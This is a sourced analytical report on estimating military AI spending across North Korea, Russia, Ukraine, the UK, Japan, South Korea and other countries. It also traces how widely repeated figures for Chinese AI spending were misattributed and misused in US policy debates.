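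The MSMT estimates that 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans worked in Russia in 2025, mostly building drones, and that each generated about $7,500 a year, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia using North Korean laborers on student visas to illicitly build drones*. That totals $113 million to $225 million a year, so most of the income from workers abroad probably comes from other countries. The government keeps 70% to 90% of the wages, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026).

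Theft now brings in the largest sums, at least on paper. In October 2026 hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. That is more than four times Janes' figure for North Korea's annual defence budget. TRM Labs and its rival Chainalysis attribute the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, according to KJZZ's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

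Not all stolen cryptocurrency becomes income. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* reports that others froze nearly $2.7 billion of the Binance money. The thieves still hold $2.4 billion in assets that nobody can freeze, but they will have to find people willing to exchange those assets before they can spend the money. The State Department put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

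The totals for earlier years also differ between firms. TRM Labs' figures imply a total of $5.4 billion for 2017 to 2025. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* gives yearly estimates from Chainalysis that add up to almost $6.2 billion for just six of those nine years. The firms may attribute different thefts to North Korea or value the coins differently, so a chart of the trend should use one firm's figures for every year.

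Much of the stolen money probably pays for nuclear weapons, as analysts often write, but 38 North points out that IT workers' earnings can also fund ports and other civilian projects. No published estimate shows how much money from any of these sources goes to military AI.

### What has come from Russia

The best-supported Russian transfers to North Korea have little to do with AI. The MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) concluded that Russia had supplied air defence systems, electronic warfare equipment, and data that helped improve North Korean missiles. A treaty the two countries signed in June 2024 commits them to cooperate on science and technology, including AI, but what either has done about it is not public.

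North Korean soldiers have fought in a war with heavy drone use, and their army has very likely learned from it, though what it learned is less certain. ISDP expects the experience to change the army's doctrine, which would cost little and might matter more than any software.

North Korea is suspected of gaining know-how from Russian drone factories. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga*, examine the Alabuga complex in the town of Yelabuga, where Russia builds the Geran, its version of an Iranian attack drone. They cite a Ukrainian estimate of up to 12,000 North Korean workers there, and they expect technicians to take home lessons about mass production. This seems plausible for anyone who helped run the assembly line, but a labourer who spent a year fitting wings would bring back much less. These skills also concern manufacturing more than AI.

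Russian help with the AI itself is also only suspected. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University said in 2025 that the North's AI effort drew on Russian technology transfers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *North Korea's Kim oversees drone test, orders AI development*. Hong Min saw signs of Russian collaboration in the drones' larger warheads and better optical guidance. Neither identified a specific program or component that Russia had supplied, and engineers can copy a drone's shape from photographs.

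Other routes to AI may matter as much. Kim Sang-bae, a political scientist at Seoul National University, lists joint research with China and freely available open-source AI in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*. If an engineer in Pyongyang adapts a downloaded model to recognise tanks, the work may involve no foreign supplier and cost almost nothing.

### A bounding exercise

An analyst who has to produce a range can multiply an estimate of total military spending by an assumed AI share. Janes' $1.47 billion is one possible total, but it may well be too low. Outsiders usually put the North's armed forces at more than a million people, so that total is less than $1,500 per person, and it also has to cover missiles, warheads and ships.

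Assuming the military takes a quarter of the economy would give a higher total. DW puts North Korea's 2024 GDP at $26.6 billion, which would make military spending about $6.7 billion. The GDP figure is also uncertain, and a UN estimate for 2023 was only $16.45 billion.

| Assumed AI share | Of $1.47 billion | Of $6.7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $1.5 million | $6.7 million |
| 1% | $15 million | $67 million |
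| 1.9% | $28 million | $127 million |
| 5% | $74 million | $335 million |
| 10% | $147 million | $670 million |

Fedasiuk and colleagues found the 1.9% share among Chinese contracts, and 10% is the highest share Acharya and Arnold assumed for Chinese military research. The others are round numbers, and none is based on North Korean data.

The highest estimate is about 450 times the lowest. The assumed share of spending that goes to AI accounts for a factor of 100, and the assumed defence budget for a factor of about 4.5. Knowing the defence budget exactly would therefore still leave a 100-fold range. None of the ten estimates reflects North Korea's actual AI activity, so they would not change if it started or cancelled projects.

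Counting people and equipment would be better, because new evidence could change the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the army buys the 10,000 drones in the earlier example every year and spends $2 million a year on their AI modules. Suppose also that 1,000 engineers work on military AI when each could have earned $7,500 a year abroad, the average for a labourer in Russia. The lost wages come to $7.5 million, for a total of $9.5 million a year.

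Those quantities are invented, but outsiders could replace them with real ones. If North Korean drones turned up in Ukraine, investigators could price the processors in the wreckage. Serial numbers from several wrecks would help them estimate how many drones the factory had made. The number of engineers would be harder to find, though university enrolments and defectors might help.

Even if the real cost were ten times higher, the $2.4 billion the Binance hackers still hold would cover it for 25 years, so money is probably not the programme's main limit. Bennett doubts that North Korea can get enough sanctioned electronics to build drones in large numbers. Kim Sang-bae writes that the country lacks advanced AI chips, sufficient data and reliable infrastructure, and reportedly uses older server processors, consumer graphics cards and mobile chips for tasks such as tracking targets. But a tracking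 module in a small drone can run on little more than a phone processor.

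## Russia and other countries

Russia announces its total defence spending but classifies much of the detail behind it. Other governments disclose more, and South Korea discloses the most. Its parliament votes on a budget with a published sum for AI and unmanned systems, though that sum depends on what officials count under the heading.

### Russia

The Russian government plans to spend 17.1 trillion roubles ($202.6 billion) on defence in 2027, according to a Reuters report on budget documents in The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises 2027 Military Spending by 27%, Budget Documents Show* (2026). That is 27% more than the 13.5 trillion it had planned for that year. It planned 12.1 trillion for 2026 but keeps the actual amount secret, and some military costs may be in other parts of the budget, according to Fakti.bg's *Unprecedented spending*. None of these figures measures spending on AI.

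Russia classifies about a quarter of its federal spending, according to Defence24's *The highest defence budget since the fall of the USSR*. In 2024 it spent 40.2 trillion roubles and disclosed 30.2 trillion. The defence ministry's public spending was 5.6 trillion. The ministry also received an unknown share of the classified 10 trillion, with the rest going to other security ministries, economic departments and federal organisations, so its total spending was between 5.6 trillion and 15.6 trillion. The 2026 budget publicly allocates 4.3 trillion to the ministry and sets aside about 12 trillion for classified spending.

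An analyst could estimate Russia's military AI spending with the residual method, by treating the secret 10 trillion roubles as military and assuming a share for AI. A 1% share would be 100 billion roubles, or about $1.2 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used, and a 10% share would be $12 billion. But Acharya and Arnold meant their range of 1% to 10% for research money, and Russia's secret spending presumably includes soldiers' pay, shells and fuel, which involve almost no AI. The 10 trillion is a better starting figure than the one for China, but there is no evidence for the AI share.

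The ministry's organisation shows where some of the money goes. For years the General Staff had a directorate for developing the use of drones, which oversaw a training and research centre, the 924th State Centre for Unmanned Aviation. Defence24's *Putin's last chance* reports that both dealt only with aircraft, while the navy and a deep-sea research directorate handled unmanned vessels and almost nobody worked on unmanned ground vehicles. In early 2022 the military had only one drone unit larger than a company, a Northern Fleet regiment. Russia now has separate Unmanned Systems Forces and is expanding them. In 2022 the ministry also set up an AI department, whose budget is not public.

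If the new force has absorbed older drone units, its growth will overstate the growth in spending, much as the Pentagon's request for its drone office did.

### What drone output can show

Most current figures for Russia's unmanned weapons count drones instead of money.

| Claim | Drones a year | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current capacity for Geran-type attack drones | over 36,000 | Estimates cited by Politico |
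| Extra airframes from a new carbon-fibre line by 2029 | about 28,000 | Experts, from leaked documents |
| Target for large drones in 2030 | about 130,000 | CSIS |
| Target for large drones in 2035 | 350,000 | CSIS |
| Planned output of 1,000 a day | 365,000 | Ukraine's commander-in-chief |

The first four figures come from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom's *Росія запланувала виробляти сотні тисяч дронів щороку* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. The last comes from Lytvyn's *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу* (2026). It is ten times the estimate of current capacity, but it may cover more types of drone, so comparing the two doesn't measure growth. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander who gave it, is fighting Russia and seeking more weapons from allies. Russian deputy defence minister Alexei Krivoruchko said in July that drone deliveries had more than doubled compared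 with 2025, according to Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), but the number delivered can't be worked out from this without the 2025 total.

The carbon-fibre estimate is the most useful because outsiders can follow each step. Internal documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, describe a new line at its Alabuga-Volokno plant that should produce up to 500 tonnes of military-grade fibre a year by 2029. Experts estimated that this is enough for 28,000 drone bodies, which implies about 18 kilograms each. Adding 28,000 to the current 36,000 gives the 78% increase in the subheading of *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026).

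A Ukrainian research centre collected the documents, and the Ukrainian government and a US House committee checked that they were authentic. Satellite images from the summer of 2026 show cleared ground beside the plant, so construction seems to have begun. The 28,000 is still a maximum for that line, because it assumes that the plant reaches full output and that none of the fibre goes to missiles or is scrapped. The plant has also relied on a Chinese state company for raw material.

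Wrecked drones are better evidence of Russia's spending on military AI than drone counts, because investigators can price the computers inside them. A count includes drones such as the basic Geran, which flies to coordinates entered before launch. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone called the V2U carried a small Nvidia Jetson computer and could search for targets by itself. But investigators can't tell from one wreck how many drones carry the same part.

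Even if all 36,000 Geran-type drones carried a $500 computer, the computers would cost $18 million a year, less than a hundredth of 1% of the planned defence budget. Programmers, training data and failed prototypes would probably cost more, but investigators can't find these at crash sites.

### Iran, Israel and Turkey

No credible public figure exists for Iran's military AI spending either. Iran publishes a budget, but it has also given its armed forces oil to sell, so even the military total is uncertain. Wreckage of Iranian drones shows which parts their makers bought, but this evidence has the same limits as in Russia. The recent war will have changed what Iran's factories can produce, so older estimates of their output are unreliable.

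Israel and Turkey publish their total defence spending but no usable figure for military AI, so analysts may look at the sales of their arms makers instead. Israel's Elbit Systems, a listed company, reports its revenue by region. Turkey's Baykar, which makes the Bayraktar drones, earns most of its revenue abroad. A company's total sales are therefore a poor guide to what its own government spends. If a drone maker sells $1 billion of equipment and exports 80% of it, at most $200 million comes from its own government, and AI is only part of that.

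Foreign aid also complicates the estimates. The United States pays for some of Israel's weapons, and SIPRI's rule is to count such aid as the donor's military spending. An analyst who counts an aid-funded purchase under Israel has to subtract it from the American total to avoid counting it twice.

### Ukraine

Ukraine plans to make 8 to 9 million first-person view (FPV) drones in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Pilots fly these drones using a live video link. The figure, which excludes bombers and interceptors, comes from an interview with Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament.

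How much AI spending this represents depends almost entirely on how many of the drones have a tracking module. If every drone carried the $200 module from the earlier made-up example, the modules would cost $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion, at least as much as CSET's figure for the whole PLA. If one in a hundred did, they would cost $16 million to $18 million. As with North Korea's drones, footage rarely shows whether a drone has a module. A sample of one brigade's stock would narrow the range more than a better count of drones would.

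Ukraine also publishes its approvals of new weapons and equipment. In the first eight months of 2026, its defence ministry approved 1,526 new models for purchase, about 91% of them made by Ukrainian companies. These include far more than drones, and the army may buy ten units of one model and a million of another.

Some of Ukrainian drone makers' sales are to foreign governments, and these belong in the buyer's spending total. The Pentagon, for example, has ordered another 1,320 attack drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones. The same applies when a European government buys drones from a Ukrainian factory for Ukraine's army.

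### India, France, Germany and the European Defence Fund

India and France each have a central defence AI agency with an annual budget. India set up its Defence AI Project Agency in 2019 with an allotment of 1 billion rupees a year, a little over $10 million. France announced in 2024 that its defence AI agency, AMIAD, would get about €300 million a year. Both figures are allotments, which may differ from what the agencies spend, and they exclude AI that the forces buy as part of an aircraft, radar or missile.

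Germany publishes a detailed defence budget but no official AI total. Much of its AI spending is presumably budgeted under other headings, such as drones, aircraft and command software, so an analyst would have to estimate the total line by line, as Sherman did for the Pentagon.

The EU's European Defence Fund provides roughly €1 billion a year for joint defence research and development, only some of it for AI. Member states pay into the EU budget and often help to fund the same projects, so adding the fund to national figures can count money twice.

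### Japan

Japan's defence ministry requested about 8.9 trillion yen ($56 billion) for the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. The request leaves out the costs of around 160 projects that a coming revision of Japan's security strategy may affect (Avcioglu, 2026, *Japan seeks record $56B defense budget amid military buildup*).

According to Boston 25 News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles*, Japan's defence ministry gave no expected cost for most of its planned AI. This includes a platform to help commanders assess battlefields and choose targets, and an "AI orchestrator" to run several AI systems together. The ministry also gave no expected cost for a secure defence cloud or for the attack drones it wants to launch from the water's surface or below it.

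The request does give a price for 17 SeaGuardian surveillance drones, which is 292.2 billion yen ($1.9 billion) according to Shephard's *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline*. Crews fly these large aircraft remotely from the ground, so most of the price is for things other than AI. An analyst who added up the priced items would count a big purchase with little AI in it and miss the command system, which is nearly all AI. Once the ministry publishes the missing costs, Japan's AI spending will seem to jump, although the plans already existed.

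Japan's SHIELD programme (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense) would use large numbers of aerial, surface and underwater drones to defend the coast. The fiscal 2026 budget included about 100 billion yen for it. The defence ministry reaffirmed the concept in March 2026, but outsiders can't tell from the 2027 request whether funding is rising until the ministry prices the remaining projects.

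### The United Kingdom

The British government published a four-year spending plan on 30 June 2026, the UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026). It covers £298 billion up to the 2029/30 financial year and names several sums related to AI:

- £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the forces
- over £5 billion for autonomous systems, including £1.5 billion for the navy and £1.6 billion for drones and Project ASGARD, the army's AI-enabled targeting system
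- £200 million for an AI investment fund called Taskforce RAID and for Project FRONTIER

The £200 million is less than 0.1% of the plan, and the three sums together are £7 billion, or 2.3%. That total may include some money twice, because the army used the targeting web in ASGARD during an exercise in May, and ASGARD is funded in the plan under autonomous systems.

The £1.8 billion also pays for much besides AI. It includes £420 million for the digital backbone (the military's networks and data services) and £740 million for linking sensors, commanders and weapons, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *UK DIP 2026*. The £740 million covers imagery analysis and mapping, but also a secret cloud and satellite navigation. Janes lists a separate £5.5 billion line in the plan for the digital backbone, which may include the same £420 million, so adding the two lines could count it twice.

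British announcements can also overlap from one year to the next. In May 2025, in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, the government promised "more than £1 billion" for the targeting web. Rozouvan calls the £1.8 billion "additional", which could mean a total of £2.8 billion. The plan doesn't use that word, and the £1.8 billion may include the earlier promise. In another 2025 announcement, the UK government said more than £2 billion of its investment in autonomous systems was new, which means that part of the total was not new.

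Most of this is planned spending. The defence secretary writes in the plan's foreword that 47 of 49 major defence projects were late or over budget when the government took office. The ministry has to report to Parliament each year on changes to the plan, starting by July 2027, and those reports should be a better source than the plan.

### South Korea

South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It includes 721.3 billion won (about $530 million) for AI and for systems that combine soldiers with unmanned equipment, 45% more than in 2026, according to *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정* (Lee, 2026). This is the best figure for any country in this section because it has a clear heading, a published figure for the previous year and parliament's approval, but it is one of several totals that officials and newspapers have used.

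| What the total covers, in billion won | 2026 | 2027 proposal | 2027 enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The "AI budget" | 160 | 361 | |
| AI and manned-unmanned systems | 496.8 | 772.7 | 721.3 |
| Drones and counter-drone systems | about 670 | over 800 | 774.6 |
| Manned-unmanned systems using AI, robots and drones | 800 | 1,200 | |

The "AI budget" more than doubles in the proposal, but part of the growth is relabelling. The ministry moved some existing IT spending into a new defence AI programme, according to Oh (2026) in *'KF-21 후속 양산·핵잠 착수' 73조 국방예산*. Drone spending rises by only 14%.

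The broadest total comes from the finance figures reported in Choi's *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영* (2026). Its largest named item is 169.9 billion won for robots that find and remove explosives. The items labelled as AI in the defence budget proposal are much smaller, such as 7 billion won for AI systems tailored to each service (OhmyNews, *내년도 국방예산 73조 2777억 원... 사상 처음으로 70조 원 돌파*, 2026).

Year-on-year comparisons need the same care because the figures can differ in scope. MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025) reported that the defense ministry had proposed 340.2 billion won for "AI-based manned-unmanned teaming" in 2026. Comparing that with the 772.7 billion won in MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026) would give growth of 127%. The ministry calculated growth of 55.5%, using a 2026 baseline with the same scope.

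South Korea has also changed what it counts in its defence total. The Ministry of National Defense's table *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years* lists the 2026 budget as 65.9 trillion won. From 2027 the government includes the conscription agency and some special accounts, which raises the 2026 figure to 67.7 trillion. The enacted 2027 budget of 72.7 trillion is 7.3% higher on the new basis, but the increase would be 10.3% if measured from the old 2026 figure.

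Funding for individual projects changed a lot during the budget process. The government's proposal kept just 3% of the money the procurement agency had requested for an unmanned ground vehicle, according to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026). The same proposal kept nearly all the money for medium-range attack drones. Parliament then cut the attack drone funding from 38.4 billion won to 0.1 billion because a dispute with the supplier over testing had halted the project, Park Su-chan reports in *KF-21 무장·아파치 성능개량 추가 예산 무산*. Parliament also raised funding for research on drone swarms from 0.1 billion won to 15.1 billion.

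South Korea's parliament cut 468.9 billion won from the defence budget because it assumed a stronger won, which makes imported weapons cheaper. This was more than half of its gross cuts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense budget for 2027 at record 72.6 trillion won* (2026) puts the whole budget at $54.7 billion.

### The figures side by side

| Country | Amount | Currency | Year | Stage of money | Scope |
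| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 17.1 trillion | Roubles | 2027 | Draft budget | All declared defence spending |
| India | 1 billion | Rupees | Each year, set in 2019 | Allotment | Projects of the defence AI agency |
| France | 300 million | Euros | Each year, announced in 2024 | Announcement | Defence AI agency |
| European Defence Fund | About 1 billion | Euros | Each year | Budget | Joint defence research and development, mostly not AI |
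| Japan | About 100 billion | Yen | Fiscal 2026 | Budget | SHIELD coastal drones |
| Japan | 292.2 billion | Yen | Fiscal 2027 | Request | 17 remotely flown surveillance aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 200 million | Pounds | Four years to 2029/30 | Plan | AI investment fund and Project FRONTIER |
| United Kingdom | 1.8 billion | Pounds | Four years to 2029/30 | Plan | Digital Targeting Web |
| United Kingdom | Over 5 billion | Pounds | Four years to 2029/30 | Plan | Autonomous systems |
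| South Korea | 361 billion | Won | 2027 | Proposal | "AI budget", including relabelled IT |
| South Korea | 721.3 billion | Won | 2027 | Enacted | AI and manned-unmanned systems |
| South Korea | 774.6 billion | Won | 2027 | Enacted | Drones and counter-drone systems |

The table has no row for Iran, Israel, Turkey or Germany because none has a public figure for military AI that would fit. Ukraine is missing because its best figure is a number of drones.

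The safest comparison is between South Korea's 721.3 billion won and its own 496.8 billion won for 2026, because both figures have the same heading. The closest match between countries is probably the 721.3 billion won and the British money for autonomous systems. Spread evenly, the British money comes to £1.25 billion a year (about $1.65 billion), against $530 million in South Korea. That is 1.7% of planned British defence spending and 1.0% of South Korea's. This suggests that Britain intends to spend more on such systems, but not that it spends exactly three times as much, because the two countries group their projects differently and the British sum is a plan.

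The Indian and French rows both list yearly allotments to a defence AI agency, but the French one is about 30 times larger. This may partly reflect how much of its military AI spending each country runs through its agency, because a military that lets each service buy its own AI can spend heavily and still have a small central budget.

The Russian row can't be compared with any of the others as a measure of AI spending. South Korea's last two rows add up to about 1.5 trillion won, but this is an upper limit because some drones may be counted in both. The two Japanese rows cover different years and programmes, so they don't show a trend.

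### Testing the contract count on South Korea

South Korea publishes both an equipment budget and AI totals, so analysts can use its figures to check whether the contract-count method works. A full test would require collecting and sorting a year of South Korean award notices, but the budget figures alone show what result the method would have to produce to pass.

South Korea's budget for acquiring weapons in 2027 is 22.3 trillion won. Applying CSET's 1.9% share for China gives about 420 billion won, which is 16% more than the "AI budget", 42% less than the total for AI and manned-unmanned systems, and about a third of the widest total. The method therefore gives a number of roughly the right size, but the share comes from Chinese contracts and could match one of the South Korean totals by luck.

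Working backwards gives the share that a count of South Korean contracts would have to find:

| Published total | Share of the equipment budget |
| --- | --- |
| "AI budget", 361 billion won | 1.6% |
| AI and manned-unmanned systems, 721.3 billion won | 3.2% |
| Manned-unmanned systems using AI, robots and drones, 1,200 billion won | 5.4% |

A count of 1.7% would seem to confirm the first total, and 3% the second. The analyst would have to decide which total the count should match before starting, because otherwise almost any plausible result would look like a success.

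The method also multiplies by the wrong budget for part of the money. Oh lists the 361 billion won under the ministry's 50 trillion won operating budget, alongside pay and maintenance. The procurement agency pays for AI weapons research separately. An estimate based on the equipment budget could therefore come close to the "AI budget" without counting any of that money.

Differences in contract size can distort the count here too, as in the example of the made-up navy. According to the business newspaper Edaily, the ministry has a programme to adapt commercial AI products quickly for military use, with 20 projects and 40 billion won in government funding by 2027. That averages 2 billion won each. The government proposed more than four times as much for explosive-disposal robots in 2027 alone. If all the robot money went into one contract, that contract would count for a twentieth as much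 as the 20 small projects.

Adding up contract prices avoids that error but can assign spending to the wrong years. The drone swarm programme should cost 106.4 billion won from 2027 to 2030, and the 2027 budget includes 15.1 billion for it. If the agency signed one contract for the whole programme in 2027, an analyst adding up contracts by year would record about seven times the money budgeted for 2027 and nothing for 2028 to 2030.

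Adding up prices in public notices would probably also reveal only part of the budget. The 20 commercial AI projects come to about 3% of the 1.2 trillion won that South Korea budgeted for AI and manned-unmanned systems over 2026 and 2027. The rest presumably goes to larger equipment contracts, military laboratories and secret work, which are harder to find in public notices.

A full count would therefore probably be within a factor of three or so of a published South Korean total, whether too high or too low. This is mildly encouraging for the PLA estimate as an order of magnitude. But South Korea publishes its project budgets, so an analyst there can see which contracts the count has missed. The analyst could measure the error by calculating AI's share of both the number and the value of the same year's awards, then comparing each with the budget for the same projects. If the share by value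 were much closer to the budget figure, it would be worth recalculating the PLA's share by value too.

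## How the estimates are used in US policy debates

Anyone can compare South Korea's figures with a budget that parliament passed, but there is no such check on figures for China. People in Washington now use some of the figures for China to mean something different from what was originally calculated.

### The $12 billion and the $70 billion

On 26 July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017. She expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020 and told her audience to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending", according to Pawlyk's *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

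Jamieson's numbers were for total spending in a country, including by its banks, shops and factories, not just spending by the government or on military AI. She offered them to put China's goal of a $150 billion domestic industry into perspective, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

She gave no source, but both numbers match published global forecasts. In September 2017 the market research firm IDC (2017) put worldwide spending on "cognitive and artificial intelligence systems" at $12.0 billion for that year. *Where Merrill Lynch Sees AI and Robot Stocks Going From Here* (Lange, 2017) quotes a bank's forecast of a $153 billion market for robots and AI by 2020, including $70 billion for "AI-based analytics". The Robot Report describes this as a forecast for the global market.

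Both amounts match these forecasts for the same two years, and the wording of the first is nearly the same. The most likely explanation is that someone attributed the world's total to China. However, nobody has shown that Jamieson's staff used them, and round numbers can match by chance.

A speech based on IDC's own breakdown would have been very different. The United States accounted for nearly 80% of the $12.0 billion, or about $9.5 billion. Europe, the Middle East and Africa came second, so Asia and the Pacific had less than half of the rest. China therefore had less than $1.5 billion, under a sixth of the American amount.

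Jamieson's figure of $70 billion for China alone in 2020 also looks odd beside IDC's forecast of $57.6 billion in worldwide spending for 2021, which implies about $39 billion for 2020. Joining one firm's figure for 2017 to another firm's forecast for 2020 would explain the implausible growth of 80% a year.

The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. In December 2018, Colorado Politics' *Pentagon says U.S. military is losing its advantage with artificial intelligence* (2018), a story about a House hearing on military AI, reported that China "plans to increase its budget" to at least $70 billion, which turned a general's estimate of national spending into a government plan. In July 2019, an opinion article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. Acharya and Arnold cite that article as an example of the confusion,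 since Jamieson had not said that the money was for research or that it was public. They estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018.

Even sceptics repeated part of the error by describing the $70 billion as a projection of Chinese government spending. MIT Technology Review did so while questioning where the figure came from, and The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* did so in 2021 while noting that nobody had ever substantiated the numbers.

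A separate claim made the $70 billion figure seem more believable. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) wrote that China's national and local governments were "clearly" spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, and noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan. Tianjin's AI fund also had a target of 100 billion yuan, but it would probably have invested no more than about $0.5 billion a year.

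### The $1.6 billion after 2021

In its coverage of CSET's study in October 2021, The Record reported that the PLA was spending $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, "on par" with the US military. But the lower figure is for equipment, based on 2020 contracts, and the higher one is for research in 2018, so they aren't the ends of a single range.

The South China Morning Post's headline, "Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research", went further than the figures in the article. The article also gave US figures for AI and for autonomous systems, which add up to a range almost entirely above the Chinese one. The $1.6 billion estimate also covered purchases, not research.

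The newspaper also misreported how many suppliers faced US restrictions. It said that only 22 of the 273 companies known to supply the PLA with AI equipment were free of US Commerce Department restrictions. Fedasiuk and colleagues had found that only 22, or about 8%, were on US export control and sanctions lists. The mistake matters for export controls because it would have led readers to think that they already covered nearly all the suppliers.

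The same estimate could also calm fears. The Record pointed out that even $2.7 billion was far below the $70 billion people had been quoting for years.

In December 2026 CBS News repeated the $1.6 billion estimate. It made a small error in dating the study to 2020 instead of 2021, but presenting a five-year-old estimate as what the PLA probably spends each year was more misleading, because the PLA has since adopted language models.

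The same story cited the Long Term Strategy Group's estimate of $158 billion for Chinese procurement. Dividing the AI figure by that estimate suggests that AI accounts for 1% of procurement, but only the $158 billion is at American prices.

The $1.6 billion estimate of China's military AI spending is not sound evidence that China is level with the United States or hopelessly behind it. Journalists used the figure in 2021 to suggest that the two were level. Comparing it with the $58.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI and command and control in 2027 would suggest that China is hopelessly behind.

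### President Trump's $4 trillion

On 2 December 2026 President Trump posted that "China is spending over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies, on their Military", Hindustan Times reported. He was urging Congress to approve the $1.5 trillion military request for fiscal 2027, which he wrote "cannot be cut", according to The Asian Age's *Need $1.5 Trillion Military Budget to Match China*.

The post gave no source. SIPRI estimates that China's military spending in 2025 was $336 billion, a twelfth of Trump's figure, and that the whole world spent about $2.7 trillion in 2024. China's entire general public budget for 2025, including schools and hospitals, was just under 30 trillion yuan, or about $4 trillion.

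The $4 trillion claim is implausible even "including Subsidies." Military subsidies would have to exceed $3.6 trillion a year, or nearly a fifth of China's economy, to make up the difference from SIPRI's estimate.

As Trump's figure implies, most outside analysts think China spends more than it announces. But their estimates range from about a third above the announced budget to about three times the budget, while his figure is more than 14 times the 2026 budget.

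The post can't have caused the $1.5 trillion request, because the Pentagon had made it months earlier. The Pentagon also had reasons for wanting the money that don't depend on whether China spends more on its military than Beijing announces. The Asian Age reported that supplying Ukraine and fighting Iran had run down American stocks of guided weapons and air defence interceptors, and the Pentagon's inspector general had warned of "strategic inventory shortfalls". The request includes $52.9 billion for critical munitions.

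### Defence budgets, acquisition and investment

Officials and lawmakers have cited Chinese investment in support of many decisions, but it is much harder to show that any number changed one. Sometimes the dates show that a decision, or the idea behind it, came before Jamieson's speech. The Pentagon had already announced its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, its first central office for AI, and she mentioned it in the speech. Trump ordered the government to prioritise AI research in February 2019, after the speech, but Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, had reportedly suggested a national AI strategy to keep pace with China in an earlier memo, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. The memo dated from May 2018, two months before the speech.

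The speech may have helped later, when Congress was deciding how much to spend. Roll Call's *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (September 2018) reported one of the more alarming forecasts. The next year, the House's draft defence bill for fiscal 2020 doubled the new AI centre's funding, though the Pentagon had asked for more. It also required a faster process for buying software, according to Breaking Defense. But Adam Smith, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, praised the bill's AI funding while saying that "odds are we are not going to go to war with China", so his support evidently didn't depend on an alarming estimate.

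Acharya and Arnold's rebuttal in December 2019 gave a lower estimate. The South China Morning Post wrote that this estimate, if accurate, would undercut some key assumptions behind calls for more American investment, but those calls continued. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory panel that Congress created, had declared a month earlier that China was investing more than the United States. When the panel later published its findings, Representative Elise Stefanik cited them to argue that China would take the lead if America failed to invest, according to Warrior Maven's *U.S. Congress, Military on High Alert to Fund AI Initiatives*. Lawmakers either had reasons that didn't depend on the $70 billion figure or never heard about the correction.

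Some arguments can't be tested against estimates of current spending. Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers* (2023) reported that a former senior Pentagon official told Congress in 2023 that "China will be able to outspend us if they choose to do so". That may be true, but it is a claim about what China could spend.

Other figures measure real spending, but not specifically on military AI. In 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, warned that China was investing "upwards of $300 billion" in energy and computing infrastructure for AI, according to *Pentagon Overhaul*. Most of those power plants and data centres will presumably serve civilians. A comparable American figure would include technology companies' spending on data centres as well as the Pentagon's request for $46 billion. *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions as Pentagon Accelerates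 Technology Race* (2025) gives China's massive investments as a reason for the US military's focus on AI. It also reports that American private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion, nearly 12 times China's.

Estimates of AI spending are hardest to find in the arguments for investment screening. In January 2024 the Pentagon published its first industrial strategy, which called for stronger safeguards against "adversary capital" (strategic Chinese investment that could make the US more vulnerable) and for reform of how the Pentagon buys weapons. In the South China Morning Post's *For US to counter China effectively, Pentagon must reform, warns first-of-its-kind report*, officials justify these changes by pointing to China's "pacing challenge", weak supply chains and weapons sent to Ukraine, but not to any estimate of Chinese AI spending.

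### Chip export controls

McFaul and Bresnick made the strongest recent case for export controls on AI chips without using a spending total. They published it on 20 April 2026, two days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was to discuss a package of bills that would restrict China's access to American AI technology.

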